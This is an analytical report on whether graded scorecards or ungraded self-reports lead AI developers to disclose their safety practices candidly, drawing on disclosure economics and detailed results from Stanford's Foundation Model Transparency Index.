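# Ranked scorecards and unranked self-reports: which gets AI developers to disclose safety practices honestly?

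## Scorecards, stocktakes and what counts as honest disclosure

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, and write internal rules about who may use them and when to release them. Nearly all of this work happens out of public view, so legislators, customers, investors and researchers learn about it mainly from the documents companies publish with each model and the answers they give to questionnaires.

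Some outside bodies grade AI companies' accounts of their safety practices and rank the companies, while others publish the companies' answers and leave the judging to readers. Grading might lead a company to disclose more, or it might reward the company for writing whatever earns a high grade. Without grades, a company may find it easier to admit a failure, but just as easy to answer in generalities. Finding out which of these happens in practice requires clear terms, because "transparency" covers several things, and one can increase while another decreases.

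### Why outsiders rely on developers' own accounts

Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose and how the model performed in internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by an international group of experts, notes that they keep much of this information private. Outsiders can question a released model and count its mistakes, but they cannot see a test that the company abandoned or an objection that managers overruled before the release.

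Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public documents and products. These rarely show the exact conditions under which a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld bad findings. Some developers let outsiders see more, but usually under private contracts, and the developers have a large say in the timing, scope and publication of the findings.

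The problem is most serious for models that a company uses internally but has not released, because outsiders cannot test them unless the company gives them access. Staff may use these models to write code, generate training data or carry out AI research, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues describe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026).

Companies have some good reasons for withholding information. Details of how a safeguard works can help an attacker get round it, and figures on computing power can reveal a firm's research plans to competitors. But Charnock and colleagues also mention a less flattering motive. A company that admits to letting its models work with little human review may attract the attention of the public or a regulator. Outsiders can't tell whether a company left something out to protect a safeguard or to hide the lack of one.

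Disclosure is no longer wholly voluntary. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. California's law, SB 53, relies on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, but empowers government bodies to verify their claims, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). Companies still largely decide what to say. SB 53 requires them to submit quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But Charnock and colleagues found that neither SB 53 nor the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI specifies which details of internal use a company should make public.

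### Scorecards and stocktakes

A scorecard is a published assessment in which an outside body gives each named organisation a score, grade or rank. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for example, a panel of experts gives AI companies letter grades. A stocktake is a collection of organisations' own accounts of their practices, which the collecting body publishes or summarises without scores or ranks. One example is the set of reports that companies file under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which grew out of a G7 initiative. In both, an indicator is one question or criterion on which the body assesses an organisation or asks it to report.

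Each of the two words stands for a bundle of features, and a scheme's designers can set the features separately.

| Feature | What can vary |
|---|---|
| Judgement | Whether anyone outside the company says how good a practice or an answer is |
| Ranking | Whether readers see the companies in order of merit |
| Publicity | Whether the public sees the answers and results, or only the company does |
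| Cost of silence | Whether a blank or a refusal lowers a mark, appears as a blank, or leaves no trace |
| Verification | Whether anyone compares an answer with evidence that the company does not control |

An assessor can tell a company that its security is poor without ranking it against competitors. Ranking companies doesn't have to involve much judgement either, since anybody could list them by the number of questions they answered. Results can also be kept private. In confidential feedback, which hospitals have long experience of, an assessor shows results only to the organisation concerned, often beside the average for its peers.

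Disclosure schemes differ in whether they penalise companies for not responding. The Future of Life Institute counts a company's response to its survey among the indicators it grades, so a company can lose marks by ignoring the survey. The organiser of a stocktake could impose a milder penalty by publishing the names of companies that declined to report. If it publishes only the reports it receives, readers may never notice which companies are missing.

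Judging a company's practices is different from verifying its claims about them. A panel can grade a company's answers carefully without learning whether they are true, and an auditor can confirm a single claim without judging whether the practice is good. Brundage and colleagues draw a similar distinction, defining verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true and evaluation as measuring or analysing a system or the organisation that runs it. Checking that a form is complete is different from both. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff confirm that a company has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not assess the substance.

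These distinctions matter when comparing two schemes. Suppose that companies admitted more failures in their Hiroshima reports than in their answers to the Future of Life Institute. The absence of grades, the absence of a ranking, or the wording of the questions might explain the difference. The companies themselves might also differ, because only willing ones file a Hiroshima report, whereas the Institute grades companies whether or not they cooperate. If two schemes differ in more than one feature, comparing them cannot show which feature mattered. Even with only two settings each, five features allow thirty-two different schemes, and only a handful exist for AI.

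Comparing a scheme with its own earlier editions raises the same problem. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much developers disclose about their models, and its compilers have revised it between editions. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) caution that the average score may change because the indicators, the companies or the way of gathering reports changed, as well as because companies disclosed more or less. They therefore compare only the companies that appear in both years, and then look separately at the nine indicators, out of a hundred, that stayed exactly the same. This makes the comparison cleaner but leaves much less material to base it on.

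### Four measures of honest disclosure

Candour means disclosing accurate information that includes one's own weaknesses, failures and gaps. It is hard to measure whole, but it breaks down into four things that researchers can look at separately:

- taking part, or whether the company responds to the scheme at all;
- coverage, or how much of what the scheme asked the company answers;
- accuracy, or whether what the company reports matches what it does;
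- admission of weaknesses, or whether the company volunteers what went wrong or is still missing.

In an invented example, a questionnaire asks an AI company, "Do you test models before internal use?" The company tests every new model for hacking ability before staff may use it, but doesn't test for biological dangers until shortly before public release. Twice in the past year, engineers began using a model before the hacking tests had finished. The company could answer the question in at least four ways.

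| Answer | What the company writes | Coverage | Accuracy | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | "Yes, for hacking ability. Biological tests come later. Twice last year staff used a model before testing ended." | Full | Matches the practice | Admits two |
| Vague | "We take a risk-based approach to testing throughout the life of a model." | Words, but no answer | Too loose to check | Admits none |
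| Inflated | "Every model passes our full set of safety tests before anyone here uses it." | Apparently full | False | Hides two |
| Missing | (blank) | None | Nothing to check | Admits none |

In all four rows, the company returned the questionnaire. If it hadn't, it would have failed on the first measure and the others would be blank. Non-response covers both unreturned forms and unanswered questions, but the two need separate counts because low participation is a different problem from incomplete answers. The inflated answer is an example of overclaiming, which means reporting a practice as better, more complete or further along than it is.

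Participation is easy to count from a desk. Coverage is nearly as easy if the counter has a rule for vague answers. Without one, the sentence about a "risk-based approach" counts as a reply. Wan and colleagues, the Stanford compilers, concede that earlier editions gave points for useless disclosures, such as a developer's description of its language model as capable of "text generation". They rewrote some indicators so that a developer must give a specific piece of information to earn the point.

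Accuracy is the hardest measure to assess. A reader who sees only the four answers cannot check whether the candid one is more accurate than the inflated one, because the evidence is in test logs and access records inside the company. Someone has to examine those records, or evidence that the company does not control.

The weaknesses a company admits are easy to count but hard to interpret. A short list may mean that the company had few lapses or that it concealed them. A company can also admit something trivial and leave out what matters. The count is informative mainly when there is another record of what went wrong.

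### Why a high score is not proof of candour

Suppose a scorecard awards one point for stating whether the company tests models before internal use. The candid answer and the inflated answer both get the point. If graders instead mark the quality of the testing, with only the company's answer to go on, the inflated answer scores higher. The company gains nothing under either rule by mentioning its two lapses. Graders could add a point for admitting failures, but unless someone verified the answers, they couldn't tell whether a company had admitted the failures that mattered.

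Under some scoring rules, a company can gain points without being frank about anything uncomfortable. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) acknowledges that it set a low bar on many indicators, usually awarding a full point where half a point might have been given, and that a developer could earn a point by stating explicitly that it does not share certain information. Each company also chose which of its models would be assessed. The researchers gave guidance on the choice but could not confirm that the model was the company's most important one, and the paper notes that a company might pick whichever model it had documented best. The index still has value as a measure of how much companies publish, which is what it was designed for.

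Readers can also confuse better reporting with better practice. A company that starts testing its models before internal use but tells no one has improved its practice without improving its reporting. Another may have tested for years and only now describe the tests, including their gaps, which improves its reporting but makes its models no safer. If a company starts publishing lapses it used to hide, readers may well conclude that it has become more careless.

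Scores built from public documents mix what a company does with what it discloses. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) graded companies on their promises and gave a zero wherever the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence that a company had kept one. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out that some of those companies may have kept the promise without publishing anything about it. Most of the promises did not include a commitment to publish, and a company might reasonably stay silent about matters such as how it detects theft by its own staff. A zero is therefore sound evidence of a gap in the public record but much weaker evidence about what the company does.

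Safety ultimately depends on developers' practices, but outsiders can hardly tell whether those practices have improved if they cannot trust the reports. Honest reporting should therefore be measured separately.

### What the cases can test

Four cases come from AI. Stanford's index has had several editions, so it can show how participation and coverage change when companies know they will be scored publicly. The AI Safety Index grades practice as well as openness, and its survey shows which companies answer when not answering can lower their grade. The promises that companies made to the White House, and later at a summit in Seoul, can show whether companies that commit publicly also publish evidence that they kept their commitments. The Hiroshima reports are the only stocktake among the four, and they show what companies write when nobody grades the answers. Outsiders can seldom compare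 any of these accounts with actual practice, so the AI cases are better evidence about participation, coverage and admitted weaknesses than about accuracy.

Corporate reporting and health care offer older evidence on whether disclosures are accurate. Companies have long reported on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, both with and without ratings, and researchers can sometimes check the reports against separate records of what the companies did. Hospitals allow closer tests, because patient deaths are recorded whatever the hospital chooses to report. New York and Pennsylvania published heart surgery results after risk adjustment, a correction for how ill the patients were. Researchers can check these report cards for upcoding, the practice of recording patients as sicker than they are to improve the adjusted results. Comparing hospitals whose results are public with hospitals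 that receive confidential feedback comes closest to isolating the effect of publicity. Hospital and nursing-home grades based on self-reported safety practices are most like the AI scorecards, because the organisation being assessed also supplies much of the evidence. Assessing the remaining feature, verification, requires evidence on auditors, evaluators who work inside AI companies, and penalties for false statements.

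## How a grade changes what a company gains by telling the truth

The AI company whose engineers twice used a model before its hacking tests had finished can admit the lapses, leave the question blank or claim a clean record. Its choice depends largely on the consequences it expects from each answer. Economists have studied this kind of decision since around 1980, usually with a seller who knows more about a product than the buyers do. They found early on that, under certain conditions, sellers disclose information without being forced to, because buyers treat silence as a bad sign.

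### Why silence can give a company away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the reasoning with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may be vague but may not lie, since the buyer can count the apples later. Suppose the label promises "at least six". If there were seven, the seller could have written "at least seven" and charged more, so a buyer who thinks it through concludes that there are exactly six. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty. A seller who foresees this does best by stating the true number. Grossman shows that this holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the customer again.

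With several sellers, disclosure spreads from the best to the worst, which economists call unravelling. Imagine five companies whose safety practices deserve scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each can prove its score at no cost, and readers know the five scores but not which company deserves which.

1. If all five say nothing, readers credit each with the average, 60. The companies at 80 and 100 can do better by proving their scores, so they publish.
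2. The silent companies now average 40, so the company at 60 publishes.
3. The remaining two average 30, so the company at 40 publishes.
4. Only the company at 20 is still silent, and readers know exactly what its silence means.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may withhold facts but not misstate them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything missing is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

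A scorecard that gives no marks for a blank scores a company's silence as the worst answer, so readers don't have to work out what the silence implies. In an unranked self-report, they have to draw that inference themselves, and they may not notice the silence.

### What stops the unravelling

In practice, sellers withhold a lot of information. Restaurants, for example, have seldom disclosed their hygiene reports until regulators made them. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the unravelling result, many of them strong, and reviews what happens when they fail.

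One assumption is that companies lose nothing by disclosing. Suppose instead that publishing would lose each of the five companies 25 points' worth of staff time or of secrets that competitors could use. The companies at 80 and 100 still publish. The company at 60 would be left with 35, which is less than the 40 that readers give a silent company on average, so it stays quiet along with the two worst. Readers can no longer identify the worst company by its silence, and a reader who assumed the worst would misjudge the one at 60. Readers face the same problem when AI companies withhold details for security reasons.

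Unravelling also depends on claims that somebody can check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to verify, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague. If nobody can check a claim, the worst company can make it as easily as the best. An AI company's statement that it takes a "risk-based approach" to testing is much closer to the doctor's claim than to the diamond's weight. Milgrom's main result requires a stronger condition, that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders can hardly do that for a company with years of internal test logs.

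Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A questionnaire with limited space similarly lets a company choose its best material, even if its whole answer is true.

Readers may also be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game in which senders chose whether to disclose private information to receivers. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information, at least without repeated feedback. Readers of AI safety reports are in much the same position, since they rarely find out what a company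 left out and so have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

Finally, the basic argument assumes that sellers know their own quality. Some theorists reviewed by Dranove and Jin found that if learning about quality is costly, a duty to disclose may lead sellers to learn less. A drug company that had to publish every finding about side effects might run fewer studies of them, and an AI developer that had to publish every test result would have a similar reason to run fewer tests. Even a company with good results may hesitate to publish them, because doing so could oblige it to publish next year's results, which may be worse.

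### When punishing half-truths leads to silence

Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, modelled a company that cannot lie but can choose what to disclose. They define greenwash as disclosing good news about environmental or social performance while withholding bad news, so that the company looks better than it is. In one of their examples, a cruise line advertised its advanced wastewater treatment but had installed it on only 3 of its 26 ships.

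The company in the model has two activities. Each succeeds with probability r, and the manager learns each outcome in time to report it with probability θ. Investors know these probabilities but not the outcomes. If the manager reports one success and says nothing about the other activity, an activist investigates. With probability α, the activist obtains proof of what the manager knew, and imposes a penalty P if the manager was hiding a failure. The activist penalizes only this kind of partial report, so a company that reports nothing avoids the penalty even if both activities failed.

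The penalty matters when the manager knows of one success and one failure, and can report both, only the success, or neither. The manager always reports only the success if there is no penalty, but never does so if the expected penalty, αP, is at least as large as the difference in value between a success and a failure. With a penalty that large, the manager chooses between full disclosure and silence, depending on how investors interpret silence. Lyon and Maxwell's formulas give the following values when a success is worth 1 and a failure 0.

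| Company | Reports only the success, no penalty | Reports both | Reports neither, high penalty | Choice under a high penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually succeeds (r = 0.8), learns half its outcomes (θ = 0.5) | 1.67 | 1 | 1.27 | Silence |
| Usually succeeds (r = 0.8), learns most outcomes (θ = 0.9) | 1.29 | 1 | 0.57 | Full disclosure |
| Usually fails (r = 0.3), learns half its outcomes (θ = 0.5) | 1.18 | 1 | 0.35 | Full disclosure |

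The company in the top row has a good reputation and patchy records. When it says nothing, investors think its manager may well not know the outcomes, which are probably good. Lyon and Maxwell describe such companies as likely to "clam up" once the penalty deters greenwash, because they do better by saying nothing than by reporting a mixed record. The public then no longer hears even about the success.

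Better records discourage silence, because investors interpret it as concealment if they believe that the manager almost certainly knows both outcomes. A company that usually fails has a different reason to disclose, because investors expect so little of it that proving one success is worth admitting one failure. Under a high penalty, a company with a mixed record stays silent only if r is greater than 1/(2 − θ). This cut-off is about 0.67 for a company that learns half its outcomes (θ = 0.5) and about 0.91 for one that learns nine in ten (θ = 0.9).

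Lyon and Maxwell conclude that governments may have reason to encourage environmental management systems, the internal procedures companies use to track their impacts. In their model, companies have no reason of their own to adopt one, because a manager who is hiding a failure would rather investors believe that nobody measured it. By the same logic, requiring AI developers to keep logs of tests and lapses could make their public reports more candid, even if the logs stayed private.

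The model assumes that the company never lies and that the activist ignores silence. These assumptions matter for AI scorecards because an AI company can overclaim if nobody sees its records, and a scorecard can deduct points for silence.

### What admission, silence and overclaiming might cost

In this example, which uses illustrative figures rather than estimates, a scheme asks a company about a weakness it has. On a scorecard, admitting the weakness does the company 10 units of harm through lower marks and bad publicity, and leaving the answer blank does 6. Overclaiming does no harm unless someone exposes it, in which case it does 40, so the expected harm is 40 times the chance of being caught.

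| Arrangement | Admit | Stay silent | Overclaim | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded, 10% chance of being caught | 10 | 6 | 4 | Overclaiming |
| Graded, 30% chance of being caught | 10 | 6 | 12 | Silence |
| Graded, 30% chance, higher cost of silence | 10 | 11 | 12 | Admission |
| Public but ungraded | 4 | 0 | 0 or more | Silence |
| Confidential, with a learning benefit of 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 or more | Admission |

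In this example, better checking alone does not lead the company to admit the truth. The company loses 10 by admitting it and only 6 by staying silent, so a chance of detection above 15% only moves it from overclaiming to silence. Penalising silence alone doesn't work either. If the company loses 11 by staying silent but the chance of detection stays at 10%, its expected loss from overclaiming is still only 4. Admitting the truth is its best choice only when it would lose more than 10 by staying silent and the chance of detection is above 25%.

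Graders could instead give companies credit for admitting lapses. If that credit cut the loss from admission from 10 to 5, companies would do better to admit a lapse than to stay silent at the original loss of 6, and a 12.5% chance of detection would be enough to make the expected loss from overclaiming equal to the loss from admission. But companies might confess only to trivial lapses.

In the ungraded public scheme, a company loses less by admitting a weakness because it has no mark to lose, but it loses nothing by staying silent. Overclaiming has no advantage over silence and still carries some risk, so the company leaves the weakness out. Under confidential feedback, admitting the weakness does the company no public harm and brings advice worth 1, which the table lists as a cost of −1. Even this small benefit is enough for the company to admit the weakness. However, the public doesn't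 see the admission and gains only if the company fixes the problem.

In a ranking, what a company loses by admitting a safety lapse also depends on its competitors. It keeps its place if they all admit similar lapses, but drops to the bottom if they overclaim and nobody catches them.

### Whether ranking itself encourages cheating

People may try to improve a rank even when nothing else depends on it. *The Dark Side of Competition for Status* (Charness, Masclet and Villeval, 2013) tested this with 585 undergraduates at two French laboratories, in 44 sessions of ten periods each. The researchers reshuffled the students into groups of three every period. Students had up to two minutes per period to decode numbers into letters, a task chosen because it was dull, and could read magazines instead. Everyone was paid about one euro per period, however much they decoded.

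Some students saw only their own output. A second set also saw the output of the other two people in their group, and so knew their own rank. A third set knew their rank and could pay to change it, either by buying up to 20 extra units of output or by reducing the other members' scores. Each unit cost a twentieth of the period's wage. In some sessions the screen also showed a gold medal for the top performer and a donkey hat for the bottom one.

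Ranking made the students work harder. In the sessions without medals and hats, average output rose by about a quarter, from 23.15 to 28.84 units. But when students could spend money to improve their rank, a substantial minority did, although a better rank earned them nothing.

| Share of students who paid to | Raise their own score | Reduce others' scores |
|---|---|---|
| In an average period, without symbols | 15% | 7% |
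| At least once in the session, without symbols | 35% | 35% |
| In an average period, with medals and hats | 15% | 14% |
| At least once in the session, with medals and hats | 41% | 51% |

In the sessions without symbols, students who bought extra output spent on average 28% of that period's wage on it. They bought more when they were second or last, or when they had tied with someone. The medals and hats made no clear difference to this self-inflation, but they increased sabotage. Sabotage cancelled most of the gain from ranking, partly because students worked less hard when others could cut their scores. Being able to inflate their own scores had no significant effect on students' average effort.

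The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of ranking on cheating, because every student who could buy output also saw a rank. The evidence that rank was the motive is the pattern of who bought output and when, and the lack of any financial reward. Buying output was also a fairly mild kind of cheating, since the instructions offered it and the other group members could see that a score had gone up. Overclaiming in a safety report is a concealed falsehood, which some people who would buy points in a game might refuse to write.

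Students differ from companies in other ways too. Charness and colleagues accept that their results probably apply only to highly educated people. They expect more cheating at higher stakes, and AI companies have customers, investors and regulators to impress. But the students faced no punishment, whereas a company that publishes a false safety claim risks being sued and losing its reputation. Several people also usually handle a company's answers, and any of them might object to a false statement or tone down a frank one.

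Even the effect on effort may not carry over to other settings. Charness and colleagues cite a field experiment by Barankay in which salespeople who learned their rank worked less, apparently because they were discouraged by ranking lower than they had expected. The laboratory results are good evidence that some people will pay for a better rank for its own sake, but only evidence from real schemes can show how often companies will inflate their answers.

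### Predictions that the cases can test

If this account of incentives is right, several patterns should appear in AI, corporate and hospital reporting.

- Companies should answer more questions where a blank costs them marks than where it leaves no trace. Those expecting the lowest scores should be the last to take part.
- Companies that made public promises without agreeing to publish evidence should report on the promises they kept and say little about the others.
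- Ungraded public reports, such as those under the Hiroshima framework, should describe many policies and admit few failures. Frequent, specific admissions would count against the prediction.
- Where graders rely on unverified answers, scores should improve faster than the outcomes they are meant to reflect, such as patients' results in hospitals.
- Hospitals that receive results in private should have less reason to manipulate their data than hospitals whose results are public, but also less pressure to improve.
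- Stricter checking should reduce false claims everywhere. Where silence remains cheap, it should also reduce the number of true claims, especially from organisations with good reputations and poor internal records.

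## Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on a broad range of data, that companies can adapt for many purposes. In October 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton and MIT began scoring developers on how much they tell the public about their foundation models. One aim was to encourage developers to share more, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Changes in the method explain part of the rise and most of the fall.

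### How the researchers score a company

The index has 100 indicators. A company gets one point for each indicator it meets, with no partial credit. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing power that go into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. In the first two editions, one indicator was whether a developer disclosed the wages it paid for data labour, the work of people who write, label or rate training material.

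The researchers assess each company on one flagship model. Two of them score every indicator independently and settle disagreements by discussion. In 2024 they agreed on about 85% of their 1,400 initial decisions. Each company sees its draft scores and can contest them before publication.

For the first edition, the researchers searched the internet for information that companies had already published. Since 2024 they have asked companies to write their own reports addressing each indicator. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the searches were expensive, could miss information, and gave companies no chance to disclose anything new. The rebuttal stage also grew to several weeks of emails and video meetings. A company could learn which missing fact would earn it another point, and then decide whether to release it.

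| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest and lowest scores | 54 and 12 | 85 and 33 | 95 and 14 |
| Developers asked for a report | None | 19 | 23 |
| Developers that wrote one | None | 14 | 7 |
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

### What companies revealed in 2024

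The 14 developers that wrote reports in 2024 released 233 pieces of new information, relating to 16.6 indicators each on average. Some of it was too thin to earn a point, but the rest accounted for 14.2 points of the 21-point rise in the average score, or about two-thirds. This is the best evidence from the AI industry that a scorecard can get companies to disclose new information.

Much of the new information was specific. Six developers disclosed new information about how much computing power they had used for training, and four about how much energy. Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, reported that training its model had emitted 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, said it employed all its data workers in Germany, under German labour law. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its first model card, a standard summary of a model's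 properties, for a model the researchers had already scored in 2023. The company's score rose from 25 to 75.

OpenAI's score rose by one point. In its only new disclosure, it admitted that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate, and said this implied it could not detect text generated by GPT-4.

Companies released more new information about labour than about any other topic, largely because three developers (Microsoft, Mistral and the group behind the StarCoder model) stated that they used no data labour from outside their own organisations. The average labour score rose from 17% to 50%, but the later figure is only 36% without those three, which implies that each of them received all seven labour points. These points were easy to earn because the three had no wages or working conditions to disclose. They explain little of the rise in the average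 overall score, because 21 points shared among 14 developers add only 1.5 points to it.

Companies were much less open about their training data, where disclosure could expose them to lawsuits. Only the StarCoder group earned points for disclosing the copyright and licence status of its data, and the average score for giving outsiders access to data fell from 20% to 7%. Companies also tended to meet the easiest indicators on a topic. Twelve of the 14 described their models' risks, but only five published evaluations of unintentional harms such as bias, and only four published evaluations of intentional harms such as disinformation.

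Some companies told the researchers they withheld information because of legal risks or trade secrets. Others said they did not have it, or found it hard to get all the necessary lawyers, engineers and executives to approve its release. If these explanations are honest, two of the conditions for unravelling were missing.

### Why a point does not mean the information is true

The researchers assess whether a company has disclosed something, but do not check the disclosure against the company's records. In 2024, for example, Writer stated that it had trained its models on 1,024 processors for 74 days, or 910,000 processor-hours. But 1,024 processors running day and night for 74 days would take about 1.8 million processor-hours, about twice that figure. The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, such as processors standing idle half the time, but the researchers reproduce the figures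 without comment, so readers cannot tell which are right.

Under a rule introduced in 2025, a company also generally earns the point if it says it lacks the information and names the party that holds it. IBM and Writer said they lacked key information from the businesses that deploy their models. Writer received full marks for usage data, even though Wan and colleagues found that no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. The rule rewards candour, but someone who sees only the score may assume that Writer published the figures.

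The results are more informative about whether companies admit weaknesses. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four evaluated risks before release and reported the results at the time. Eight listed the safeguards they had trained into their models, and three published evidence of how well these worked. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, even though training on test questions inflates a model's score.

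Wan and colleagues point out that good test results help sell a model, whereas disclosing its risks could lead to lawsuits. Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts this kind of selective reporting when nobody penalises it.

### How much of the 2025 fall was real

The scores of 58 and 41 are not directly comparable, because the researchers had changed most of the indicators and made several stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), which averaged 21.5. Two of the three highest scorers from 2024, the StarCoder group and Aleph Alpha, were no longer included.

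Nine companies received scores in both years.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change since 2024 | Wrote its own 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 | Yes |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 | No |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 | Yes |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 | Yes |
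| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 | Yes |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 | No |
| Average of the nine | – | 55 | 49 | −6 | |

These nine companies' average score fell by 6 points, about a third of the headline fall, and Mistral alone accounts for 4 of the 6. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its flagship model changed from one that anyone could download to a closed one. The other eight companies' scores fell by only about 2 points on average, under stricter indicators, but that average combines large gains at IBM and Writer with large losses at Meta and OpenAI.

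Some companies did disclose less. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave figures for the computing, energy and carbon emissions from training its flagship model. For its 2025 flagship it gave none of these figures and referred instead to its computing suppliers' sustainability programmes. It also stopped disclosing the size of its training data. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider and wrote much less about how it enforces its usage rules. Meta had listed the kinds of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2 but published no such list for Llama 4.

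The companies told the public less about their new models than they had about older ones, and a change of indicators cannot explain the difference. This does not mean that they retracted what they had said about the older models.

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), an outside audit, applied the same 24 indicators from the 2025 index to 41 releases from 17 families of models that anyone can download. The indicators concern pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The score fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between one release and the next, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Later releases lost credit for an indicator 38 times and gained it 28 times, a net loss of less than half a point per comparison.

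An unchanged total could also hide losses. Two successive versions of OLMo, an open-source model, both scored 17, but the newer one had gained three indicators and lost three others. The audit left out closed models such as GPT and Claude, and it credited a new release for earlier documentation only if the developer had said it still applied. Even so, the results suggest that disclosure declined gradually, by far less than 17 points.

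### Who took part and how they scored

Of the 23 companies the researchers contacted in 2025, seven wrote reports. The researchers wrote reports for six others they considered important and left the remaining ten unscored. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page. One company that declined did not consider itself an AI developer, another thought this kind of transparency did not suit a business that sells to other businesses, and a third said its team was too busy.

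Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and all had scored above 50. Amazon, Google and OpenAI had scored in the 40s and wrote reports again. This pattern doesn't fit the explanation that low scorers avoid scrutiny, but a company's 2024 score may not have been a good guide to the score it expected under the new indicators.

Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points in 2025, against 25 for those whose reports the researchers wrote. A company can include facts that no outsider could find, but secretive companies may also be less willing to write a report. Wan and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by looking at six indicators that a company can meet only by making something public, such as its terms of use. Companies that wrote reports met 4.6 of these on average, and the others met 3.5. The others therefore seem to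 have been less open anyway, but this gap is proportionally much smaller than the gap in total scores. Writing a report probably raised scores substantially, although six indicators are limited evidence.

Companies could also raise their scores by responding to the draft. Scores rose by an average of 9.7 points at that stage, and AI21 Labs' score rose by 19. Anthropic did not write a report but engaged extensively with the researchers afterwards, and it outscored four of the seven companies that wrote one.

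IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition and includes points for six indicators that no other company met. Almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of the researchers' examples, so its score partly reflects how carefully it filled in the form. The researchers disclose that the Stanford centres that house the index have partnerships with IBM and Google, and say these did not affect the scoring.

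### Why five large developers scored alike

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with AI safety. In 2025 they scored between 31 and 46 on the index, in the middle of a field that ranged from 14 to 95. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a particularly low ranking but have little reason to seek a high one.

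Earlier scores are consistent with this. The gap between the highest and lowest of the five shrank from 42 points in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Amazon has climbed 27 points since 2023, when it had the lowest score of any company. Meta had the highest score that year and has since lost 23 points, as might happen if a company gains too little from leading the table to defend its lead.

But very high and very low scores tend to move towards the average anyway. The five companies are also all guarded about how they build their models, and all have the staff to write the usage and privacy policies that earn many of the points for distribution and use. The Forum might also coordinate what its members disclose, although Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that it does.

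Companies with similar totals can also make different choices about what to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, but Meta matched each of the other four companies on fewer than 70. The scores alone don't show what any of these companies was aiming for. Interviews with the staff who decided what to disclose would be better evidence.

Customer demand may partly explain why other companies aim higher. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the top three in 2025, sell mainly to businesses, which may want to know about a model's data and risks before they build products on it. Some developers told the researchers in 2024 that they took part because customers had asked about transparency. But Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses, and it scored only 39.

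### Whether the index caused the gains

The researchers argue that the index probably contributed to the improvement in 2024. All eight developers also scored in 2023 did better, by 19 points on average. They think the index gives companies concrete targets, gives employees who favour openness more influence, and makes it easier for journalists, investors and customers to apply pressure. They also cite Kogen's study of a similar ranking, which scored technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. Kogen interviewed companies and campaign groups and concluded that the ranking had clearly influenced companies.

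In 2025, eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues similarly credit the index with some of these disclosures. According to a study that shares authors with the index, most companies that made promises to the White House had published nothing about such protections by the end of 2024.

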